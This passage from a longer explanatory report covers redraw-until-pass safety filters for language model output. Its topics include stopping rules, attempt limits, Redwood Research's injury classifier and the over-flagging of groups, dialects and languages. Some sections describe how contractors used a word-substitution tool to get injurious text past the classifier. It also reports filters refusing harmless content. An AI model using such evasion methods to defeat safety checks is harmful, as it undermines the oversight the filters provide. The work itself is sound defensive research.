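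Iyengar also tested a loop that, after each failure, updated its estimates of how likely each generator was to solve the task. It then gave the next attempt to the generator that seemed most likely to produce a correct, accepted answer relative to its cost. On a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success as using the whole budget, at 5% to 25% lower cost. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 percentage points on average. Switching generators after failures added little beyond that, except when budgets were small. In a safety system, the same estimates would instead support ending attempts on a prompt that keeps failing.

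Operators also need to choose the threshold and the attempt limit together. In Iyengar's tests on software repairs, the best plan for a single attempt used no checker, because a rejected repair had no replacement. The best plan used a lenient threshold with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points compared with the best choice for each number of attempts. A safety operator can't drop the classifier when only one attempt is allowed, since no answer is better than a harmful one, but a stricter threshold still makes more sense when the system can replace a rejected harmless draft.

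Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a stopping rule for loops that revise the same draft instead of starting afresh. Let b be the probability that the current draft is valid, α the chance that a revision fixes an invalid draft, and β the chance that it spoils a valid one. Another revision helps only if

(1 − b)α > bβ

which means that b must be below α/(α + β). They tested the rule on school maths problems with deliberately mismatched revision prompts. Five compulsory revisions cut the share of valid answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. The rule stopped after 0.72 revisions on average and ended at 72.2%, which is not reliably better than making no revisions at all. In a similar test, independent redraws showed no such collapse, so redrawing avoids this particular danger.

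Their results also show that the rule needs reasonable estimates of the error rates, as would a stopping rule for redraws. One checker accepted valid and invalid answers at almost the same rate, which made the estimates so poor that the rule kept allowing revisions. Validity fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without revisions. An operator who underestimates the miss rate on hard prompts would similarly allow too many attempts.

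### Choosing a limit from the worst case

An operator who doesn't know the mix of prompts can instead set the limit from the worst acceptable risk. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) takes this approach with a group of models instead of a classifier. In each round, the algorithm picks one of k models at random to write a draft, then calculates how likely each of the k models was to write that draft. The chance of acceptance is the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. A draft that only one model was likely to write is therefore usually rejected, which protects against an attacker tampering with a single model. After R rounds without an acceptance, the algorithm abstains.

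With at most R rounds, the chance of a harmful output is provably no more than R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the prompt. If each round accepts a draft with probability Z, the chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R. As R increases, the chance of abstaining falls exponentially, while the bound on risk grows only linearly. But Z is large only if the safe models often agree on what to write, and the bound is of little use against prompts that make most of the models produce harmful output.

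The same reasoning gives a bound for a loop with a classifier. Each attempt delivers harmful text with probability at most pm, so K attempts do so with probability at most Kpm. Since p can't exceed 1, the chance is at most Km for any prompt. If the classifier misses no more than 5% of harmful drafts on any prompt and the operator will accept a 10% risk on the worst prompt, K can be 2. It is hard to find a value of m that holds for every prompt, including prompts no one has thought of yet.

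*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) treats abstention as a flaw to remove. Its version of consensus sampling guarantees a response after a limited number of rejections and tries to compensate by identifying and excluding unsafe models. An operator with a single generator and a classifier has no safer subset of models to use, so guaranteeing a response would mean delivering text when the evidence of a problem is strongest.

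### Waiting time and computing cost

Retries add little compute on average. With the mix of 99% ordinary and 1% hard prompts, the system generates an average of 1.04 drafts per request at K = 2, 1.05 at K = 4 and only 1.12 with no limit. Each draft also needs a check. If a draft takes g units of compute and a check takes v, the average compute per request is (g + v) times the average number of drafts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, likewise treat each check as a separate expense in their theory of what AI agents cost to run. The check matters most when the classifier is itself a large language model and v is close to g.

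If the stopping rule also counts the resources an attempt uses, the expected benefit minus the expected harm must exceed g + v. This can lower the best limit but never raise it. It hardly affects the second attempt, which succeeds for most of the requests that reach it. The third is less worthwhile, since 91% of the requests that reach it have hard prompts.

Waiting time is a bigger concern for users whose drafts fail. If a draft and its check take six seconds, a request that goes to a fourth attempt takes 24 seconds. Dorner and colleagues cite this delay as a practical drawback of redrawing, since each new draft can't start until the last one has been checked. But they also prove, under mild assumptions, that redrawing until a draft passes is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average compute.

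A compromise is to generate one draft first and the remaining drafts all at once if it fails:

| Way of allowing three drafts | Average drafts per request | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1.05 | 3 rounds |
| One, then two together | 1.08 | 2 rounds |
| All three together | 3 | 1 round |

If the system picks at random among the accepted drafts in a batch, all three arrangements deliver harmful text equally often. The compromise cuts the longest wait by a third but uses about 3% more computation.

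### Limits in practice

Working systems have used very different limits. The loop that Welbl and colleagues built at DeepMind allowed four drafts, one system that rewrites with feedback allows three attempts, and a story generator with a very strict filter allowed 100. Ranking these limits with the stopping rule requires the details of each system. The DeepMind loop returned the lowest-scoring draft instead of a refusal when no draft passed, so the main reason to stop at four is the computation needed to generate more.

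A limit of 100 is also less risky if the threshold is strict enough. Suppose a classifier rejects half of all harmless drafts but misses only 0.1% of harmful ones. With the same mix of prompts, a prompt must be rejected seven times before it is as likely to be hard as ordinary. Even with no attempt limit, the chance of delivering harmful text for a hard prompt is 3.7%, compared with 49.2% for the earlier, more lenient classifier.

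Commercial services differ in whether they retry. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents on tasks that sometimes triggered the providers' cybersecurity safeguards, found that only the OpenAI route retried a refused request. Every refusal from Anthropic ended the trial. In another set-up, the vendor sent flagged requests to a fallback model, which handled 29.9% of all requests.

Switching models after a rejection makes sense because a redraw goes back to the generator that probably caused the problem, with the same probability p of a harmful draft. A fallback model that is less able to write the harmful text, or more likely to refuse, has a lower p, so a draft that passes is more likely to be harmless. But it may also write a worse answer to an ordinary request that was rejected by mistake. In the example, 76% of first rejections concern ordinary prompts, and a redraw from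 the original generator serves those users well. Only 9% of second rejections concern ordinary prompts, so an operator who wants to keep trying at that point has much more reason to switch models.

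## Strict thresholds: the filtered story generator

A stricter threshold usually makes accepted text safer, and a loop can make up for the extra false alarms by generating more drafts. The strict classifier above has m = 0.1% and f = 50%. For prompts whose drafts are all harmless, a block-once filter using it would refuse half of requests, while a loop with K = 10 would refuse about one in a thousand and average two drafts per request. The odds that a delivered text is harmful would be about 25 times lower than with the more lenient classifier (m = 5%, f = 2%), because the factor m/(1 − f) falls from 0.051 to 0.002.

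The argument works when a prompt has many good continuations, as the opening of a story does, and the classifier rejects some of them more or less at random. Losing half of them then hardly matters. But a parent who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child needs one particular answer. If the classifier rejects that answer, the loop can deliver only a vague or wrong one, however many drafts it generates.

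### The injury filter

In 2021, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, began building a story generator that would never describe anyone getting hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophic actions that a powerful AI system must not take even once. The lab first aimed for a filter so reliable that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The results appeared in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues.

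The system reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. It fails if the new sentence introduces an injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Any injury bad enough to leave a bruise counts, and so do illness and death. Damage to robots and skeletons doesn't count, so the contractors who labelled the texts had to ask whether injuries to vampires and the Terminator did.

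The researchers generated stories with GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they trained further on fan fiction. To check the drafts, they used DeBERTa V3, a classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 labelled texts. They treated the label "unsure" as an injury to make the classifier cautious. The loop regenerated rejected drafts up to 100 times and output nothing if every draft failed.

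To choose the threshold, the researchers measured how stricter filtering affected readers' preferences. Contractors compared pairs of continuations for the same prompt and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The team used these comparisons to estimate how often readers would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text at each threshold; 50% would mean that the filter did not affect quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this figure stayed above 48%, which was about 0.002. The classifier therefore rejected any draft that it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury.

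### Results on ordinary stories

For the main test, contractors labelled 100,033 new texts, each a random prompt with one unfiltered continuation. They found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%. The researchers tested a baseline classifier and three others whose training data included texts designed to fool it. Each classifier in the table after the baseline was trained on the same data as the one above it, plus one more kind of these texts.

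| Classifier | Misses in 2,447 injurious texts | False alarm rate | How often readers preferred filtered text | Estimated injuries per 100,000 delivered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 3.0 |
| Plus texts written by contractors | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 4.9 |
| Plus automatic paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 3.4 |
| Plus rewrites made with a special tool | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2.2 |

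Without a filter, about 2,400 texts in 100,000 contained an injury, so the loop cut the rate by a factor of roughly 500 to 1,100. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, but readers barely noticed a difference in quality.

The last column is a weighted estimate. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explains that prompts that often lead to injuries have to count for more because the loop draws more drafts for them. The researchers generated 100 extra continuations per prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, then weighted the prompt by one divided by that rate. For the final classifier, the formula pm/a with average error rates gives 2.7 injuries per 100,000, while the weighted estimate is 2.2. Both figures are based on only two misses, so their agreement doesn't show that the average rates are good enough.

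Rejections were concentrated on certain prompts. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random texts but 50% to 60% of the drafts that the loop generated, because prompts with low acceptance rates contribute more drafts. If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 75%, the loop would need 1.33 drafts per delivered text. With 50% to 60% of drafts rejected, it needs 2 to 2.5, which still takes little compute for a short sentence.

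For some prompts, the loop found no acceptable draft. Ziegler and colleagues list about thirty such prompts across the four classifiers. Many were already violent, such as one where a minotaur charges at the narrator. Others were harmless, describing the ingredients of a potion, the genetics of eye colour, and an angler who feels a tug on the line. Generating more drafts is unlikely to help with the harmless prompts, because the false alarms have a common cause.

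Redwood Research had suggested making the classifier stricter after each rejection to offset the higher risk of late attempts, but the loop in the 2022 paper kept its threshold fixed. Tightening the threshold would be an alternative to a low attempt limit, but only if the classifier's scores still separated harmful from harmless drafts at the lower thresholds.

### Why the strictness cost so little

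The preference figures understate the filter's effect on the texts it changed. As Redwood Research points out, if the unfiltered draft would have passed anyway, either system could just as easily have produced either text. Readers will therefore prefer each system half the time in those cases. Only about a quarter of comparisons involve an unfiltered draft that the classifier rejects. For the overall figure to be 49.4%, readers must have preferred the replacement in about 48% of that quarter, which is still a small loss.

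A more serious limitation is the choice of prompts. According to Redwood Research, fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. An average over random excerpts therefore shows mostly that the filter does little damage to scenes where an injury was unlikely anyway. It provides little information about fight scenes, where the filter may remove most of what the generator would write.

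The test also covered only the next sentence. Ziegler told Filan that this might have made quality easier to maintain than over a whole story. He expected a long story to get boring if the system had to avoid injuries at every step.

Ziegler also agreed that the open-ended task made it easier to use a strict threshold. He expected a real loss of quality on tasks with less freedom, such as telling a story with a particular outcome. The paper attributes much of the reliability to the strict thresholds and leaves open whether they would reduce quality as little on other open-ended tasks.

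### Training on texts that fooled the classifier

The researchers had hoped to gain more from adversarial training, finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. In the first round, contractors wrote texts that contained an injury but received a low score. In the second, OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3 paraphrased these texts, and people checked the results. In the third, contractors edited texts that contained injuries, using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed possible replacements for each, sorted by how much they would lower the score.

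The contractors then attacked the classifiers again. With the tool, the average time to find a miss rose from 13 minutes for the baseline classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes, although the 44-minute figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes).

On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference to the miss rate. The baseline and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious texts. The low miss rate therefore came from ordinary training and a strict threshold.

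The same classifier can thus look very reliable or quite fragile, depending on how it is tested. At the baseline's estimated rate, someone reading randomly chosen delivered texts would find about one injury in every 33,000, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. This comparison makes the loop look somewhat less reliable than it is, because the contractors could edit the final sentence as well as the prompt. The generator would almost never write some of their sentences, so the loop would almost never deliver them.

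### The researchers' later verdict

Redwood Research reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but the researchers wrote that "we fell well short of that target". Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training hadn't reduced their rate, and some of the remaining misses were flagrant. The researchers also said their first announcement had been too positive in tone.

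One of the flagrant misses contains the words "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by irrelevant military advice. A researcher found it with the rewriting tool in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the strict threshold of about 0.18%. Lowering the threshold to 0.09% would catch this text, but it would also reject more harmless drafts, and an attacker could keep editing to lower the score further.

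The retrospective gives several possible reasons for the weak results:

- The contractors had instructions to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text. Most of them did so by making the injury vague, so the classifier had few flagrant examples to learn from.
- The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Contractors could therefore use the same simple tricks repeatedly.
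- The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the edited texts, which would make it look more robust than it was.
- The model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although about two thirds contained an injury.

Redwood Research left open the possibility that adversarial training can work, since better choices in training might have produced better results. Its conclusion also does little to weaken the case for strict thresholds, because the baseline classifier had already cut injuries in ordinary stories by a factor of about 800 without any adversarial training. However, that result applies only to prompts that nobody had designed to defeat the filter.

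### Two misses or three

The test set was large for the field but far too small to rank the classifiers. They missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of the 2,447 injurious texts. For 2 misses, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.295%; for 3, from about 0.025% to 0.36%. Adversarial training could have halved or doubled the miss rate on ordinary text without the test showing a clear difference.

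Suppose the true miss rates were 2 in 2,447 and 3 in 2,447. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require a separate sample of about 95,000 injurious texts for each classifier. With 2.4% of texts injurious, that means labelling nearly four million texts per classifier. Testing both on the same texts would reduce the total, because the classifiers make many of the same mistakes.

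The estimates for delivered text are just as uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0 to 5.6 injuries per 100,000 for the final classifier and 0 to 7.0 for the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues warn that these intervals are probably too narrow. Their weighting makes some prompts count up to 100 times as much as others, so one undiscovered miss on a heavily weighted prompt could raise the estimate substantially.

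With so few misses, the measured miss rate also depends on how injury is defined. The nine misses in the table involve only four texts, because the classifiers often missed the same one. The researchers considered just one of the four clearly injurious. In it, a character says that she won't die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." The text that all four classifiers missed refers to someone's past life, which implies that the person once died. Neither of the final classifier's two misses was clear-cut. Even if the researchers had relabelled both as harmless, zero misses in about 2,445 texts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was below about 0.12%.

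### Showing a rate below one in a million

An operator with millions of users needs evidence about much lower rates. If the true share of harmful texts among delivered texts is r, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

(1 − r)^n

To rule out a rate of one in a million or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when r is 0.000001. That requires n to be about three million. A quick approximation, known as the rule of three, is that zero failures in n trials rule out rates above 3/n. If the sample does contain failures, it has to be larger:

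| Harmful texts found | Delivered texts needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

Showing that the miss rate m is below one in a million takes even more work, because only harmful drafts count. The classifier would have to catch three million of them without a miss. In the story task, 2.4% of unfiltered texts were injurious, so contractors would have to label about 123 million texts to find that many.

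The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. Two contractors labelled each text in the main test and disagreed on 391 of the 100,033. At the same rate, a sample of three million would produce about 11,700 disagreements to settle. If both contractors overlooked a subtle injury, the text would be counted as harmless, and the classifier may well overlook the same kind of injury.

Checking drafts that only just passed can find more of the classifier's mistakes with fewer labels. If scores are accurate probabilities, texts with a 0.9% chance of being harmful contain nine times as many misses as the same number of texts with a 0.1% chance. Beyond this, Redwood Research described a "no-free-lunch theorem". Any other method that can pick out the classifier's likely mistakes could also run as part of the classifier, which would then stop making them. For example, if disagreement with a second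 model reveals likely mistakes, the classifier could include that model, although running both on every draft takes more compute.

### Faster ways to estimate rare events

Ziegler and colleagues suggested using methods like adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one sample in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the chance of reaching the sixth is one in a million. A program can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of samples by restarting from those that got furthest.

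Researchers have since applied a version of this to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The event is a model ranking one specific token as the most likely to come next, which a program can check exactly.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which is closer to what an operator needs. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and corrects for the difference between the two versions. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need an average of 10,000 drafts to find a single case. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier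 and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting the sampling towards partly written texts that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

These methods reduce the number of drafts needed, but the harmful drafts still have to be identified. For a loop, the event to count is a draft that the classifier accepts but a careful person would reject. If another classifier makes that judgement, the estimate leaves out harmful texts that both classifiers miss. The methods are also new, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

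### Later tests of strict redrawing

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment in 2025 or 2026, with a very strict threshold, whole texts regenerated on an open-ended task, and people checking for failures the classifier missed. The closest later test is in the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues, who gave GPT-2, a small language model, the unhappy opening of a short story and required a happy ending. An automatic scorer had to rate the last sentence above 0.98 for positive sentiment.

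Only one draft in 200 passed. If every opening had this acceptance rate, a loop limited to 100 drafts would produce no story for about 61% of requests. Kim and colleagues then trained the generator to imitate the texts that passed and kept the filter. The acceptance rate rose to 30.6%, and the stories remained about as varied as those from redrawing alone. Asking the model for a happy ending also raised the acceptance rate, but the stories became more alike and turned cheerful too early.

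Training the generator can make a strict threshold practical even when the original generator rarely meets it. The filter is still needed because this kind of training makes unwanted texts less likely but doesn't rule them out. The experiment provides no evidence about how often the filter lets unwanted text through, since the automatic scorer defined success and nobody checked whether it was right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the system could still produce undesirable text if the filter misclassifies it.

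Other recent work has moved away from redrawing whole texts. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a system that, when the safety score drops, returns to an earlier step and samples several replacements. Einbinder and colleagues redraw one token at a time. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which also checks text during generation, calls whole-text redrawing "often computationally infeasible". That is fair for a task that takes 200 drafts per story, but the injury filter needed only two or three.

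## False alarms and the text that disappears

Readers barely noticed the story filter's false alarms, because another sentence usually worked just as well. For the same reason, they probably wouldn't notice if a filter kept rejecting one kind of harmless text. Users can see a false alarm from a block-once filter because it refuses an innocent request. A loop delivers a different draft instead, and the user never learns that there was an earlier one.

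### How a topic thins out

Suppose people ask a system for short love stories without specifying the couple. All the drafts are harmless, and a fifth of them are about gay couples. The classifier rejects half of the drafts about gay couples but only 2% of the others. Here is what 1,000 users receive:

| | Stories about gay couples | Other stories | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 800 | 0 |
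| Block-once filter | 100 | 784 | 116 |
| Loop with K = 4 | 113 | 887 | Fewer than 1 |

Both filters cut the share of gay couples in delivered stories from 20% to 11.3%. If the false alarm rate is f₁ for a topic and f₂ for everything else, filtering multiplies the odds that a delivered text is about the topic by

(1 − f₁) / (1 − f₂)

which is 0.5/0.98 here, or about a half. The attempt limit doesn't affect this. The loop is therefore no more biased than the block-once filter, and it even delivers 13 more stories about gay couples. But the block-once filter also produces 116 refusals, 100 of them for drafts about gay couples, and some of those users will complain. The loop gives them nothing to complain about.

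A user who explicitly asks for a gay couple is better off with the loop than with the block-once filter. If the generator always includes the couple, the filter refuses half of these requests and the loop refuses only about 6%. But suppose a user asks for a poem in a dialect, and the generator writes 10% of drafts in standard English instead. If the classifier rejects 80% of the dialect drafts and 2% of the standard ones, 35% of the poems the loop delivers will be in standard English.

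*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of loss. In one, a response filter flagged a safe answer that challenged a harmful stereotype, and the user got a refusal citing a policy against promoting stereotypes. In another, a rewritten answer passed the filter but no longer named the apps the original had recommended. The study's yes-or-no measure of usefulness didn't register the omission.

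### DeepMind's 2021 study

Welbl and colleagues examined how well their four-draft loop suppressed toxic text and what else it might remove. Their generator was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web pages. Their classifier was BERT, a small language model from Google, which they trained further on online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

The separate scorer that graded the output was Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. They used 100,000 prompts and continuations of about 20 tokens, and also had the generator write without a prompt. Here is how often at least one text in 25 was toxic:

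| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| With the loop | 31% | 5% | 1% |

This measure is demanding. If each continuation of a prompt had a 1.5% chance of being toxic, the prompt would still have a 31% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

The researchers also had people rate 300 continuations from most versions of the system, with at least three raters for each. They oversampled texts with high toxicity scores, which had become rare, and corrected for this in the averages. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with the automatic scores, so the filtering did suppress toxic text.

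The automatic scores became less reliable as the filtering got stronger. People judged far fewer of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest filtering, most of these texts were false alarms. The false alarms mentioned identity groups disproportionately often. Perspective also gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

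Part of the explanation may be that false alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts when toxic texts are rarer. For example, a scorer might flag 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 texts in 10,000 are toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones. If filtering reduces the toxic texts to 25 in 10,000, it flags 20 toxic texts and about 100 harmless ones. The false alarm rate is still 1%, but 83% of the flagged texts are now harmless.

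These were Perspective's false alarms on texts that the system had already delivered. They suggest that the 31% and 5% in the table overstate how much toxicity remained, but they don't show which harmless drafts BERT had rejected. The quality ratings don't show this either. Raters found the loop's output as comprehensible, grammatical and relevant to the prompt as unfiltered text, to within about one percentage point, but a good text could still have replaced a draft about someone else.

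### The same study's results for filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues also removed toxic documents from the generator's training data, and their clearest evidence of harm to particular groups comes from this method, not from the loop. At the strictest setting, they kept only the 22% of documents that Perspective scored at 0.05 or below.

They then measured the new generators' loss per token on real texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a large rise on texts about a group means the model has become worse at predicting them. Loss rose for every group, but it rose more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English (the study's term).

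The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original generator's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the generator trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 random examples and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

The losses looked much more reassuring when filtering happened during generation. Always picking the lowest-scoring of four drafts, a slightly stronger filter than the actual loop, raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for each of six groups. But the researchers proved that loss can rise only slightly even when a filter removes almost everything about a topic.

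### Why loss hardly registers a missing topic

The loss on one token is −ln of the probability that the model gave it. Loss per token is the average over a document, so for a document x with n tokens and total probability p(x), it is −(1/n) ln p(x).

The proof concerns a loop without an attempt limit, in which even a draft that fails the check has a small chance, ε, of acceptance. Let c(x) be the chance that the loop accepts x, which is 1 if x passes the check and ε if it fails. The probability that the loop delivers x is

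q(x) = p(x)c(x) / Z

where Z is the average chance of acceptance over all drafts. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, q(x) is at least εp(x). Taking −(1/n) ln of both sides shows that filtering raises the loss per token by at most

−(1/n) ln ε

Suppose ε is one in 100 million and, to use an example from the paper, the classifier flags every text that mentions a female actor. The loop then almost never outputs text about female actors. On a 1,000-token article about a female actor, the loss per token rises by at most 18.4/1,000, or about 0.018. The unfiltered model's loss on web text was about 2.4, so the increase is less than 1%.

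The rise is so small because the loop makes the whole article less likely by a single factor, ε, and the average spreads that effect over 1,000 tokens. The logarithm shrinks the rise further, so cutting ε from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million only doubles the bound. At the smaller ε, the bound for a 20-token sentence is 0.92, which would be hard to overlook.

The same reasoning applies to a loop that returns its last draft after K rejections. The loop can return a text that fails the check only if the first K − 1 drafts also fail, so ε is (1 − a)^(K − 1). With an acceptance rate a of 75% and K = 4, ε is 1/64, and loss on a 1,000-token document rises by at most 0.004. If the loop refuses instead of returning the last draft, ε is zero and the loss on any rejected document is infinite.

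Small differences in loss can hide large numbers of rejections. For a redrawing loop with BERT's threshold at 0.01 and ε at one in 100 million, Welbl and colleagues report that loss per token rose by 0.21 for Wikipedia sentences about European Americans and by 0.30 for those about Hispanic Americans. Their calculation adds 18.4 to the total loss for each rejected sentence and nothing for the others. If the sentences average 30 tokens, the classifier must have rejected about 34% of the first set and 49% of the second. Different sentence lengths could account for some of that gap, but both rates are high for Wikipedia text.

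Counting topics in whole texts is more informative. An operator can compare the loop's first drafts with the texts it delivers, since the system already generates both. In the love story example, separate samples of about 270 texts each would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 11.3%. If a topic appears in only 0.7% of first drafts and the filter halves that, each sample needs about 6,700 texts for the same chance. The comparison also detects losses only in topics that someone has thought to count.

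### Groups and the words around them

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. These are the false alarm rates on four collections of text:

| Service | ToxiGen (mostly machine-written) | Civil Comments (long comments) | HateXplain (short posts) | SBIC (implied stereotypes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
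| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as counter-speech, which quotes or answers hateful remarks to oppose them. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

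Newer classifiers may be less sensitive to the name of a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models as hate speech classifiers, using sentence templates identical except for the group. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had a false alarm rate of 10.4% on all harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

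This is good evidence that comparisons using different sentences for each group can exaggerate bias. But there were only 96 harmless templates, too few to rule out modest differences. Whatever the cause of the rejections, a loop that rejects reclaimed slurs still removes the speech of the people who use them. Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

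Rejecting a reclaimed slur in generated text may not be a false alarm. Welbl and colleagues argued that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use such words, even where members of the targeted group safely can. They accepted that this would be wrong for some applications. Drafting dialogue for a novel seems to be one.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that guard models and training-data filters over-flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged. This figure is the share of flagged text that was harmless, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless text that gets flagged. It can be very high even for a fairly accurate classifier if nearly all the text it checks is harmless.

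### Dialects

Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets in the DeepMind study above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Some of those tweets may have been toxic, but *How AI Fails* (2025) looked only at harmless posts and found that a toxicity model had a higher false alarm rate for African-American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes. So an operator can't remove the gap by choosing a better single threshold.

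A more lenient threshold for the dialect alone would reduce false alarms on text written in it. But Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that it would also weaken the protection of the dialect's speakers.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) found that rewriting prompts in dialect grammar substantially changed the performance of image generators' text filters, while adding a matched amount of typos barely changed it. This suggests that the filters aren't just reacting to unfamiliar spelling or wording. Indian English was an exception, with almost no effect beyond that of typos, so not every non-standard variety is affected this way.

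### Languages

Sabadin and colleagues, who work for or advise a company that makes moderation systems, tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of them were the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model. The harmless texts resembled hate speech on purpose, for example by quoting it to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table adds the factor m/(1 − f), by which passing the classifier multiplies the odds that a text is harmful:

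| Language | Qwen3Guard: false alarms | Misses | Factor | PolyGuard: false alarms | Misses | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.12 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.23 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.16 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.89 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.96 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.92 |

Both models can hardly tell harmful from harmless Hindi on this test, even though they raise the fewest false alarms in that language. Qwen3Guard rejects 20% of the harmless Hindi texts and 23% of the hateful ones, so a loop using it would discard Hindi drafts almost at random. PolyGuard rejects harmless text most often in Arabic, and it also misses far more hate in Arabic than in English.

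These rates are for deliberately difficult texts and would be lower for ordinary writing. The guard models were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. But the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model may disproportionately flag text from some demographic, linguistic or cultural groups.

Unbalanced training data can produce this kind of bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model for user prompts, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful examples from English. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Adding harmless examples in every language helped only partly. In the developers' own tests, the smaller released model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English,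 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages. Regenerating the response can't fix these false alarms, because the guard checks the prompt, which stays the same.

Local training data may reduce false alarms more than broader coverage does. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard model built for Taiwan's linguistic context. It had a lower false alarm rate there than general models that were larger or had more training data.

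## Rewriting with feedback instead of drawing again

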